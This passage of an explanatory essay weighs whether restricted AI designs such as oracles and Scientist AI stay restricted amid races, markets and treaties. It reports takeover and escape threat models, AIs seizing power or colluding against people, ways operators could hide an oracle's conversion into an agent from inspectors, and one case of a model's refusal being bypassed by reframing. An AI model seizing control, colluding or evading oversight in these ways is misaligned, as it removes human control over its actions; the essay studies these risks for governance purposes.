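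Critics reply that many of the "actions" in Branwen's examples are harmless. Choosing which picture to study next, or how long to work on a problem, is very different from running a company. They add that language models get most of their intelligence from predicting a fixed collection of text. Builders might therefore keep the useful kinds of agency and leave out the dangerous ones. Branwen's essay also cites Eric Drexler's 2019 argument that narrow tools will win out economically despite the benefits of agency.

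These replies weaken the claim about intelligence more than the commercial claim. As Branwen puts it, people want to arrive without having to drive, rather than get good advice about which route to take.

*Tools want to become agents* adds an argument that applies even if the owner never wanted an agent. Someone who asks a tool for the best plan wants one that makes good use of the available resources, such as money, energy and staff. The AI is also a resource, and may be the most capable one. A hospital manager who asks how to shorten waiting lists might learn that the cheapest way is to let the AI run the appointments system. The tool could recommend this without any desire for freedom, and the recommendation could be correct.

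### How easily a restriction comes off

Some restrictions are just settings. An operator could set the weight on Overman and Bayati's penalty to zero between tasks, or lower a quantilizer's *q* until it behaves like a maximiser. Scientist AI's guardrail can also be removed without retraining, and Bengio told Wiblin that somebody who wanted AIs to replace humanity "could just remove the guardrail".

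Restrictions that shape what a system learns take more work to undo. A MONA agent has never been rewarded for setting up a later reward, so its owner would have to train it further before it became good at long-term schemes. Wiblin raised a similar difficulty about predictors. A year or two before the interview, leading models knew a great deal but struggled to use a web page, and developers had to train them much more to make them useful agents. Removing an oracle's restrictions might therefore produce only a clumsy agent.

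Bengio expects a predictor to overcome this by studying records of what other agents did and what happened next. It could then estimate which action is most likely to achieve a goal. Preparing it this way would take time and money, but probably far less than building the predictor did. It would also make the predictor a better adviser, so an owner could do most of the work of turning it into an agent without deciding to build one.

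### Reasons for letting a system go

In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala lists several reasons why people might deliberately free a system they know how to confine. The most familiar is profit. A company run by an AI might make faster and better decisions than its competitors, who would then have to do the same or lose business. Established companies may hold back because they have a lot to lose if the AI malfunctions, but this gives start-ups a chance to overtake them by taking the risk. Sotala cites algorithmic trading as a field that still trusted computers with enormous sums after a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 2012.

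Armed forces face similar pressure. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe American plans to move the operators of robot weapons from "in the loop", where they order each potentially lethal action, to "on the loop", where they supervise and step in if something goes wrong. Operators of some missile defences already had only seconds to accept or reject the computer's plan.

Builders might also loosen the restrictions for moral reasons. Some people may think it wrong to confine a mind, and a designer might come to see an AI as something like a child that deserves its freedom. That feeling should have less force for a system that really has no goals, since it would have no use for freedom.

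Builders may also lift a system's restrictions because they are confident that it is safe. They might think it is too weak to do much damage, or that they have given it the right values. Some may be right, but the chance that at least one group is wrong grows with the number of groups. If each of ten groups has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging a dangerous system as safe, the chance that at least one does so is about 65 per cent.

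Sotala's last reason is desperation. Someone who is dying, or whose country is losing a war, might release a system known to be dangerous. If they care mainly about their own survival, even a small chance that the AI will save them is better than near-certain death. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala later added criminals and terrorists, who might release a system for their own ends.

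Sotala does not estimate how likely any of these reasons is. The evidence is best for profit, because businesses have been automating work for centuries, while the other reasons are supported mostly by imagined cases. But a measure that addresses one reason may not address another. For example, a heavy fine could make release unprofitable without deterring someone who expected to die within the week.

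### Advice that nobody checks

An owner can keep every restriction in place and still lose control of the decisions. Sotala and Yampolskiy also worry that people will come to follow an oracle's advice without checking it. Their example is APACHE, an expert system that advises doctors. Friedman and Kahn warned in 1992 that, as the medical profession came to trust APACHE, acting on its recommendations might become routine and challenging them might become harder. The system could end up determining clinical decisions, though officially it only gave advice.

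People also defer to avoid blame. Officials often follow procedures to the letter so nobody can hold them responsible for a mistake, and following a machine's advice might protect them even better. Sotala imagines a company where no employee will risk their job by contradicting the AI, because it has never been wrong.

Deferring can even be the sensible choice in each case. Suppose an oracle gives 10,000 answers, of which 10 are wrong. A doctor who checks them all catches 5 of the errors but mistakenly overrules 1 per cent of the correct answers, so checking prevents 5 mistakes and causes about 100. A hospital that only counted mistakes would tell its doctors to stop checking, and would lose its protection against the rare answer that could do enormous harm.

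According to Resilient Cyber, people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93 per cent of its requests for permission. New users let it work without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who have used it 750 times do so in over 40 per cent. Most of the requests may deserve approval, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. They seem to have moved from checking every step to supervising the whole task. That may work well for software, where people can usually notice a mistake and reverse it, but it offers little protection against a single irreversible act.

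Deference matters most for tool AI, which relies on people to reject bad plans. It matters less for a counterfactual oracle that works as intended, because that oracle gains nothing by misleading the people who trust it.

### How many builders, and how much harm from one

Few organisations can afford to train the most advanced models, but as costs fall, a handful of careful companies become less likely to be able to keep the restrictions in place by themselves. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. The price customers pay to reach a given benchmark score has fallen even faster, by a factor of between 5 and 13 a year.

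These figures cover running an AI, not inventing one, and cheap computing gives latecomers only the abilities that the leaders had years earlier. By then the leaders would have better systems, which they could use for defence. Genewein and colleagues expect people in direct contests, such as attackers and defenders of computer networks, to keep needing the best models. The spread of older systems is therefore most worrying if those systems are already dangerous.

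Sotala argues that an AI could cause a catastrophe, defined as serious worldwide damage with at least ten million deaths, without surpassing people at everything. It might need only one crucial ability, such as making biological weapons, breaking into computers or manipulating people. Human intelligence is already enough for someone who controls a nuclear arsenal to cause a catastrophe. But the level of ability an attacker needs depends on the defences, so better vaccines or more secure software would raise it.

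Other AIs might also restrain a rogue system. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss proposals for a community of AIs of similar intelligence that police one another. They think such a community might stop a single system that went wrong, but it would not help if most of the systems shared the same flaw. Competition could also give an AI a reason to try to seize power early, even with a poor chance of success, if it expects a stronger rival to do so first. A failed attempt could still kill millions.

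The claim that one unrestricted system may be enough is the hardest of the four premises to assess. It is fairly convincing for a superintelligence far ahead of everyone else, but much less certain in a world of many comparable systems, where more depends on how many owners have removed the restrictions.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, constructed a mathematical model of teams that trade safety for speed. There are *n* teams, each hoping to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum *M*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of

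c − s

finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. For restricted designs, *s* can stand for how much of the restriction a team keeps.

A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

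Suppose two bitter rivals, with e = 1 and M = 1.5, don't know how capable either of them is. Both start with complete safety, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.0067. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, so the team gains about 0.0067. It also loses 0.005, because the cut adds a 1 per cent risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team benefits from lowering its safety, and the same is true for the other team.

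They keep cutting until the gain from a further cut equals its cost:

s × e / M = 1 / n

which gives

s = M / (e × n)

or complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. For the two rivals, *s* is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25 per cent. Each team's expected value has fallen from 0.5 to 0.375, and each still wins only half the time. Both would do better if they agreed to take full precautions, but once they had agreed, each would again gain by secretly making a small cut.

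The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. With M = 1.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these figures:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

The risk is lowest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak cuts more precautions to compensate. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader cuts just enough precautions to stop the second team from overtaking. With e = 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. However, Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that teams need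 to reach an agreement.

In their model, more enmity always increases the risk, and more teams usually do. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. With e = 0.5 and M = 6, the chance of disaster is about 2 per cent with two teams and about 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

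Designing restrictions so that teams give up little capability helps a great deal. With M = 10, a team that drops every precaution gains only a tenth of the full range of capability. Five bitter rivals who knew nothing about anyone's capability would take full precautions. But if they all knew one another's capability, the chance of disaster would still be about 22 per cent, because the two leading teams are sometimes nearly level.

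The model is more useful for showing that teams who understand the danger and want to avoid it can still choose a risk that all of them would rather not take. Its percentages are not forecasts, because it assumes that teams choose their precautions once, know exactly how much danger each cut adds, and compete for a single prize. Real teams might become more careful after a near miss, or they might doubt that there is any danger, in which case they would cut more than the model predicts.

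### The market for agents

By late 2026 the leading companies were selling agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that agents make business sense and users want them. The rewards have been large. According to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Anthropic became the first AI laboratory to sell shares to the public, which made many of its employees millionaires and some billionaires.

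The same demand has affected Scientist AI, the best-known attempt to build a system without goals. Wiblin describes the biggest practical objection to it as "the world wants agents, and Scientist AI isn’t one". Bengio has since been working on turning the Predictor into a capable agent, and believes he can give it the same kind of safety guarantees, though the 2026 proof does not cover the agent. He described the agent as the next step in his research programme after the guardrail, which weakens this as evidence of commercial pressure. He also said that he could have communicated the idea better, since his presentations had concentrated on predictors without goals. Still, he accepted that a predictor which only answers questions does not meet the demand.

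Wiblin suggested that a leading company would hesitate to move a fifth of its staff to Scientist AI, because it would fall behind its main competitor if the idea failed. A company already behind might be more willing, because an unusual bet could put it ahead. Bengio found this plausible, but neither could name a company likely to try it.

Not all the evidence supports the incentive argument. Branwen acknowledges that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some fields. Companies that sell agents already pay for monitors to watch them, and Bengio's short-term plan is to improve those monitors. Customers seem to accept safeguards that let them use an agent more confidently. This suggests that the market favours some restrictions over none, but it gives no reason to expect restrictions strict enough for a superintelligence.

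Governments have also backed a restricted design. By April 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors, but training a full-scale Scientist AI from scratch would cost billions. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two governments have since promised the group 300 million Canadian dollars. This money supports work that competing companies had neglected. But safety was not the project's only attraction. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, also praised it for strengthening his country's "sovereign AI capacity".

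## Whether the first builder could make agreement unnecessary

The argument about incentives assumes that several groups will have powerful systems at the same time, which may never happen. If the first group with a working oracle could use it to stop everyone else from building anything dangerous, that group would be the only operator and would have nobody to make an agreement with.

### Karnofsky's head start

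In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, a transcript followed by six weeks of emails, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed a tool AI that would work like a general-purpose Google Maps and recommend the best plan for any goal. Karnofsky thought that turning one on a day before anyone else would be a decisive advantage, because the owner could quickly develop superweapons and gain control of the world, including anyone trying to build a rival machine. He thought the owner would not need to let the machine rewrite its own code, and would probably be afraid to.

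Karnofsky raised this possibility as a reason to doubt that the Singularity Institute's research would ever matter, not as a recommendation. He called the machine "enormously dangerous" because it would help its users get whatever they wanted, and thought it would be safe only with a well-meaning user who let other people impose checks. Tallinn pointed out that rival owners would have strong reasons to sabotage one another's machines and to keep their own from sitting idle while a person decided what to ask next. Karnofsky agreed, but expected the first reckless owner to have won by then.

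Tallinn also thought that an owner who tried to take over the world this way might destroy it by accident, through a software bug or an ambiguous question. He put the chance of Karnofsky's whole scenario below 10 per cent, because it required that the first general AI be of this kind, that it have no harmful side effects, and that nobody use it to build a more dangerous kind. Other evidence brought his estimate below 1 per cent. Three independent conditions with a 45 per cent chance each would all hold about 9 per cent of the time. But these conditions are probably not independent, since a team careful enough to avoid side effects is also less likely to build something worse. Multiplying their probabilities may therefore make the scenario look less likely than it is.

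### What the papers on containment leave out

Sotala argued in the comments on the LessWrong post *Focus on technical solutions to x-risk rather than political or societal* that even an AI that wants to stay in its box is no protection if other people have reasons to let their own AIs out. Trying to be first is also risky, because a race leaves less time for safety.

Another commenter replied that everyone who had done useful work on oracles already knew this. According to the commenter, they recognised that the world would end if people "let several organizations have an Oracle AI for a significant amount of time", and they were studying whether a group that had the only oracle for six months could save it.

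Sotala answered that the papers didn't say so. He had checked four, published between 2010 and 2016, and found that they discussed only whether containment was feasible. One of them, *Thinking inside the box*, ends by suggesting that the creation of superhuman AI may be "potentially survivable", which gave him the impression that successful containment would be enough. The commenter said that researchers could not have put the real plan in a serious academic journal, and that they also had a reason to keep it out of public debate, because it sounds too much like "trust us, you need to let us run the universe".

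The commenter admitted that this claim about private beliefs was hard to check. Armstrong's published work suggests the opposite, at least in part. His argument that libertarians, communists and religious groups could all accept the same standard for a safe oracle makes more sense if several of these groups might own one. But Sotala and the commenter agreed that containing one oracle does not deal with the others.

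### Honest answers to harmful questions

Several oracles could be a problem even if each is honest and stays in its box. *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI*, another LessWrong post, suggests that Hitler and Gandhi could both accept the instruction to stay inside the box and answer accurately. A reader objected that an oracle built this way would also tell Hitler how to make a biological weapon, and began a list of forbidden questions with no obvious end. A further comment noted that you would want much the same from your own oracle, but would want "the other guy's Oracle" to refuse certain questions.

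The designs described earlier remove the machine's reasons to mislead people, but people can still use its answers to do harm. Suppose a low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a list of power stations. The list is harmless to read, but if someone asks which station's loss would harm a city most, an attacker could use the answer to decide where to strike. The city's engineers need the same answer to protect the station.

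Perhaps a clever enough AI could find advice that helps the engineers but is useless to the attacker. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) examines this possibility. In its opening example, Claude Opus 5.5 refuses to suggest ways to make a coworker unhappy. When the user claims to be the target and wants to be prepared, it lists tactics the coworker might use, which also answers the first request.

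### The trade-off between helping defenders and attackers

The paper's main model is a game between a defender and an attacker, who each choose once, at the same time. It is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains the other loses. A table *A* gives the defender's payoff for every pair of choices. Each side can mix its options at random, with probabilities *p* for the defender and *q* for the attacker. If both play as well as possible, the defender's average payoff is the value of the game:

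v(A) = max_p min_q pᵀAq = min_q max_p pᵀAq

The defender's best mixture is called a maximin strategy, and the attacker's is called a minimax strategy. An AI that can calculate both gives public advice without knowing which side is asking.

Suppose a guard can protect only one of two warehouses each night. A successful raid costs 3 at the northern warehouse and 1 at the southern one:

| | Raid North | Raid South |
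|---|---|---|
| Guard North | 0 | −1 |
| Guard South | −3 | 0 |

The guard's best plan is to protect the northern warehouse three nights in four, which limits the average loss to 0.75 wherever the attacker goes. To find the attacker's best plan, let *q* be the chance of raiding North. The average loss must be the same whichever warehouse the guard protects, so 1 − *q* = 3*q*, and the attacker should raid North one night in four.

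A game this small is easy to solve. In a very large one, finding the attacker's plan from scratch is "P-hard", meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in a time bounded by some power of the problem's size. But the paper proves that an attacker who knows the defender's plan only has to solve a set of linear equations, because that plan shows which options matter. This puts the problem in a class called DET, which computer scientists believe, but have not proved, is easier than P as a whole. The result covers "generic" games, which exclude rare cases with too many exact ties.

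The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve any problem the defender can, and any problem in DET. Three things then cannot all be true:

- **Maximal helpfulness:** in every game, the AI tells the defender enough to work out the maximin strategy.
- **Non-maximal harmfulness:** in at least one game, the attacker still cannot work out the minimax strategy.
- **No situational awareness:** both sides get the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

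The proof is that if the advice always lets the defender find the maximin strategy, the attacker can use it to find that strategy too and then solve the equations. If the attacker needs the AI's help in at least one game, any two of the conditions are compatible, because the AI can advise the defender privately, publish its advice, or say nothing.

Harm here means only that the attacker gains a guarantee of doing at least 0.75 of damage on average, even against a guard who never saw the advice. A guard who follows the advice still never loses more than 0.75 on average, however much the attacker knows. The theorem therefore does not prove that public advice leaves the defender worse off than silence would, or show how much help the AI would have to give up to avoid helping the attacker.

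The loss is easier to measure in a second model, in which the AI has information that the players lack. Two people, one of them the defender, each choose one of two places to search for treasure. If only one chooses correctly, that person gets all of it. Otherwise they split it equally. Without advice, each expects half the treasure. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender expects three-quarters. If it tells both, each expects half again.

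Sometimes the AI can do better by publishing only part of what it knows. Another game has four equally likely situations. Two favour the defender once everyone knows about them, and the other two favour the attacker. If the AI publishes only the first two, the defender's expected payoff rises from a half to three-quarters.

However, the AI's silence can also reveal information. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. Without an AI, the attacker chooses a minor attack, which leaves the defender with a payoff of 2. Now suppose the defender has an AI that can prove what it says, and everyone knows it is on the defender's side. If the defender is strong, the AI says so and the attacker stays away, giving the defender 3. If the AI says nothing, the attacker infers that the defender is weak and launches a major attack, giving the defender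 −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The defender would do better if the AI could commit beforehand to staying silent.

One option is to vet the users. The paper notes that leading companies already do this when they first release some of their most advanced models only to approved organisations. An AI could also ask questions that a real victim could easily answer, although an attacker might lie or behave well for months to gain access. Another option is to make the advice less exact for everyone, but competition discourages companies from selling worse answers.

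The first-builder plan is an extreme form of vetting in which only one user is approved. If several companies operate oracles, vetting by one does not stop an attacker from using another's oracle or owning one.

### What the plan would require

The owner needs a lead long enough to turn answers into control. Karnofsky thought a week would be plenty, while the LessWrong commenter spoke of six months. Even if the oracle designed a weapon on the first day, people would still have to build, test and deploy it before a rival's oracle began answering questions. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* casts doubt on whether an oracle could remain the only one, since building it would be evidence that others were possible. Secrecy might lengthen the lead, but it would make it harder for anyone to check what the owner was doing.

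The plan also needs an oracle that can supply inventions and strategies. Counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles are poorly suited to supplying either, so the owner would probably need a planner like Karnofsky's, which lacks the proofs that support the narrower designs.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) argues that people could not check such a planner's answers. If it names a DNA sequence and says the resulting protein will cure cancer, they may be unable to verify even that the protein will fold as predicted. Rewarding the machine for accurate explanations creates other dangers. In an example Yudkowsky takes from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient commits suicide. The prediction was accurate, and the disease is gone at no cost. A hospital could take the time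 to test a suggested drug on cells and animals first, but an owner with a one-week lead would have to take much more on trust.

A reduced-impact AI is especially unsuitable for stopping every other builder in the world, because doing so would be an enormous change. In the earlier example, a takeover was better than doing nothing only if the weight on the impact penalty, μ, was below about 1.11. If stopping all rivals has a similar impact, the owner must set μ below the same figure, and the penalty no longer rules out takeovers. The owner could instead exempt a single message from the penalty and have people carry out the plan it contained, but would then be relying on an unrestricted oracle.

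A quantilizer has a similar difficulty. It rarely achieves what ordinary actions almost never achieve, and making it select much more strictly would remove most of its protection. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum question *What are the risks of an oracle AI* says the owner generally has to do something useful enough to prevent another company from destroying the world, without destroying it by accident.

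Finally, other people have to trust the owner, or be unable to resist. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss a comparable case in which researchers copy their minds into computers, and the copies think much faster than everyone else. With enough of a lead, the researchers might avoid trading safety for speed, but they would hold tremendous power and have to be extremely trustworthy. Karnofsky's condition that the user accept checks and balances is hard to enforce against someone who can overpower whoever does the checking. A government that expected a rival to gain this power might also attack first, even if the rival's intentions were good.

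These objections aren't decisive, because the alternatives could fail too. Sammy Martin, a researcher on AI governance, compares seeking a strategic advantage with developing AI cooperatively and with a global moratorium, and thinks all three have enormous downsides. Cooperation might be too weak if powerful AI makes attack much easier than defence, and a failed moratorium could leave the most reckless developers in the lead. Martin therefore doesn't think the risks of seeking an advantage rule it out, and asks when they are worth taking. The case for a first builder is strongest if catastrophe is close, agreement has clearly failed, and one fairly careful group is well ahead, though whoever is ahead has an obvious interest in believing all three.

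### Using the lead for research or inspection

An owner could use a lead in AI without trying to rule anyone. In his 2012 critique *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky suggested that a tool AI could help design a safe agent. The tool could show its reasoning and let researchers test a proposed goal before giving that goal to an agent. He expected this to make all earlier work on the problem obsolete.

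This is a much more attractive use of a lead, because the owner doesn't need superweapons and other people can examine the results. It also suits restricted designs better, since an oracle can help by predicting the outcome of an experiment or checking a step in a proof. But a safe design protects the world only if other builders use it. In the LessWrong exchange, Sotala cites Seth Baum's argument that beneficial AI is partly a social challenge, because somebody has to motivate developers to choose the beneficial designs. A good enough result could provide some of that motivation. Most companies would willingly adopt a safe agent if it was also cheaper and more capable than the unsafe kind, but they would still have a reason to refuse it if it was slower or more expensive.

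Karnofsky favored security measures as well as research. He expected that anyone who launched an unsafe agent to gain power would ignore safety theory, so he thought the right response was to stop people from launching such agents. A government could impose these security measures within its own country, but elsewhere it would need other governments' consent or the power to coerce them.

The owner could also use the oracle to help inspectors, for instance to estimate from electricity records whether a data centre was training a forbidden system. If states trusted the estimates, they could accept limits that they would otherwise reject as impossible to check. This use makes agreement easier rather than unnecessary, and it depends on who controls the oracle. An inspector known to favour one side could reveal that side's weaknesses by keeping quiet about them, as in the game with the strong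 and weak defenders. States might therefore prefer an inspector whose disclosure rules they had all approved beforehand.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that building a powerful AI first would give anyone control of the world. They expect AI's effects to spread over decades, as those of electricity did, and think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent.

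They separate inventing a method from building products with it and from getting people to use them. A sudden advance in methods does not by itself change the economy, because the later steps can only happen so fast. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until their owners redesigned buildings and jobs around it. Safety concerns slow progress further. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned by playing against itself for a few hours, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades of the same kind of improvement because their mistakes could kill people.

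They also found that most of about 50 systems for making decisions about people, such as those that predict who will commit a crime, still used decades-old statistical methods. A hospital tool for detecting sepsis had looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases once in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

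This is a good argument against Karnofsky's week. A superweapon is also a product that people have to build and test in the real world, and an oracle's prediction that it will work may be wrong for reasons that appear only in use. The argument is weaker for attacks on computer networks, which need no factories and no consent from the people they affect. Some of the evidence is also out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Companies were not yet selling agents capable of long tasks, so the survey is weak evidence of how fast such agents spread.

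If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a first builder could not make agreement unnecessary, but agreement would be less urgent. They recommend resilience, which means preparing societies to withstand and recover from many kinds of failure. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. That warning applies at least as much to one company seizing control of the world as to a treaty.

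### Balance among many systems

Another possibility is that many AIs keep one another in check, so that no single owner or system can dominate. Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies* mentions an early version, which Anders Sandberg proposed in 2001, and calls it underdeveloped. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a later version by J. Storrs Hall, who expects a great variety of AIs, with the moral ones restraining the rest.

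Having AIs police one another avoids asking people to guard machines far cleverer than themselves. But the AIs might share a flaw, and Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that whether they are fast enough to stop a rogue system depends on how capable that system is. A network of AIs a hundred times as intelligent as any purely human network could still lose to a more sophisticated newcomer. The policing AIs might also unite against people instead of against the rogue, and they may be less independent than they appear, since developers reuse one another's methods.

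With oracles, the balance would be between their owners, because an oracle doesn't police anyone. Much then depends on whether an answer helps attackers or defenders more. Suppose an oracle finds a flaw in a program that runs on a million computers. An attacker has to write one piece of malicious code, while the defenders have to update a million machines. If 99 per cent install the update within a week, 10,000 are still exposed. But if the defenders learn of the flaw a month before anyone else, they may be able to protect nearly all the machines.

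A lead of a few weeks could therefore help defenders even if it is far too short for taking over the world. The lead would have to recur with each new generation of oracles, and each time the leading owners would have to share their warnings with the people who run the vulnerable machines, including in rival countries. A single leader that withheld its warnings, or used them to attack, could undo the defenders' advantage.

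## What an international agreement would have to specify and check

An oracle's owners decide whether its warnings reach the people who need them and whether it stays limited to answering questions. Governments that wanted to rely on restricted designs would have to agree on which systems count as restricted and who may build anything else. They would also need rules for using restricted systems together, such as whether oracles must share erasure events, and a plan for dealing with breaches.

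Most proposals under discussion in 2026 aim to stop or slow every kind of superintelligence, so they contain little about joint use. They are more useful on definitions, inspections and penalties, which any agreement would need.

### Where to draw the line

A ban on any AI that could lead to human extinction would be hard to apply. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that regulators have to act before the harm occurs, so their definition can't depend on the harm. Export controls and product-safety laws already make people liable for creating a dangerous situation, whatever they intended, and nuclear treaties ban particular steps towards a weapon. The essay calls for equally precise thresholds for AI. A rule that a system must "only answer questions" would not be precise enough, since Yudkowsky and Armstrong had trouble defining this for a single machine.

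In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre would forbid AI systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence. He thinks systems with two of these properties need careful management. He is least worried about systems with only one, such as a program that bids in auctions (autonomous), a small language model (general) or AlphaGo (highly capable at one game). His rule would still allow what he calls passive oracles, even smart and general ones.

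Aguirre also wants guarantees for any system that acts by itself. A guarantee states the probability of some failure and justifies that estimate, as engineers already do for other dangerous machines. He hopes builders will one day prove mathematically that, for example, a person can always switch the system off. So far, such proofs work only for quite short programs and simple properties.

Computing power is easier to measure than autonomy. Training compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform, and inspectors can estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work on technical governance at MIRI, propose banning new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, includes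 a full draft treaty. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training it.

An oracle and an agent can take the same amount of computation to train, so a cap on training computation restricts both equally. A fixed cap also allows more capable systems as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a rate Scher and colleagues cite, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today will take 10^22 in a little over four years.

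The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 lists the abilities it would prohibit. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, it would ban any AI that exceeds human performance in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity, as well as any system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describes two of these traits as the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions.

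This list probably covers too much. Reason points out that the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to automate research and hack into computers, so the bill would apparently outlaw systems that companies already use. A poker program that bluffs can arguably deceive people. The list would also cover restricted designs, since a Scientist AI that knew enough biology to warn of a dangerous virus could probably help someone design one, even if it had no goals.

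Sanders and Casar's early summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the ban to systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden abilities. A similar clause about autonomy would be worth including in an international agreement because it would cover an oracle that its owner could turn into an agent in an afternoon.

| System | Aguirre's line | Cap on training | Sanders–Casar bill |
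|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman program for one board game | Allowed | Allowed if the training was small enough | Probably allowed |
| Superhuman general oracle | Allowed with careful management | Banned if the training was too large | Banned |
| The same oracle, with software that carries out its answers | Banned | No change | Banned |
| Ordinary agent that can do AI research | Depends on how capable it is | Banned if the training was too large | Banned |

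An agreement on restricted designs needs to distinguish an oracle from the same oracle with software attached. Only Aguirre's line does this, but it is the hardest of these lines to check.

### What inspectors could see

Inspectors could record new AI chips at the factories and track the chips to the data centres that use them. They would have few sites to cover. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and that two or three companies dominate production of the specialised memory.

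They would also have to find the chips that people already own. The largest data centres are easy to spot from their size and electricity use, but small ones are not. The table combines Scher and colleagues' judgements about concealment with the training speed they assume for Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip.

| Hidden H100 chips | Chance of finding them | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
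|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very good | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably good | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Poor | 4 months | 32 years |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore exceed the proposed cap in less than two weeks. Scher and colleagues set the cap below the level at which they expected AI to be dangerous, so exceeding it would not necessarily produce a dangerous system. A training run a hundred times larger would take the same cluster three years, although better algorithms would shorten that.

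Inspectors can't tell from a chip count what kind of system is being trained. The best time to find out is before a run begins, when they can read the training code. They could check, for example, that a MONA agent gets no reward for the later results of its actions, that a counterfactual oracle gets no reward for answers people read, and that a Scientist AI's training data label claims as claims rather than facts. The MIRI draft would require developers to hand over all the code and data for any run above 10^22 FLOP.

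A builder might show inspectors one program and run another. To catch this, inspectors could repeat part of the declared work and compare the results. But even an honest builder can't promise that the system learned what the code rewards. Rubi and Johannes showed that systems with different aims can score equally well in training, and inspectors can't tell which one they have by reading the code.

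Inspectors can test the model after training. Tests are good at finding abilities, such as knowledge of weapons, but poor at telling an oracle from an agent, because any oracle that gives good advice about long plans must be able to work them out.

A small amount of further training could also turn a predictor into a competent agent. Under the MIRI draft, a training run below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval, and 16 H100s can do that much computation in about a week. Nobody knows whether this would be enough to turn a superhuman predictor into an agent.

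The last stage to check is everyday use, when an operator could install software that turns an oracle into an agent within minutes, then delete it before an inspector arrives. Continuous monitoring would make this harder. Inspectors could search the logs for outgoing connections to other software, or for long series of questions that each contain the result of the previous action. But the logs would also reveal customers' secrets, and an operator could still copy the answers to an ordinary computer elsewhere and act on them there.

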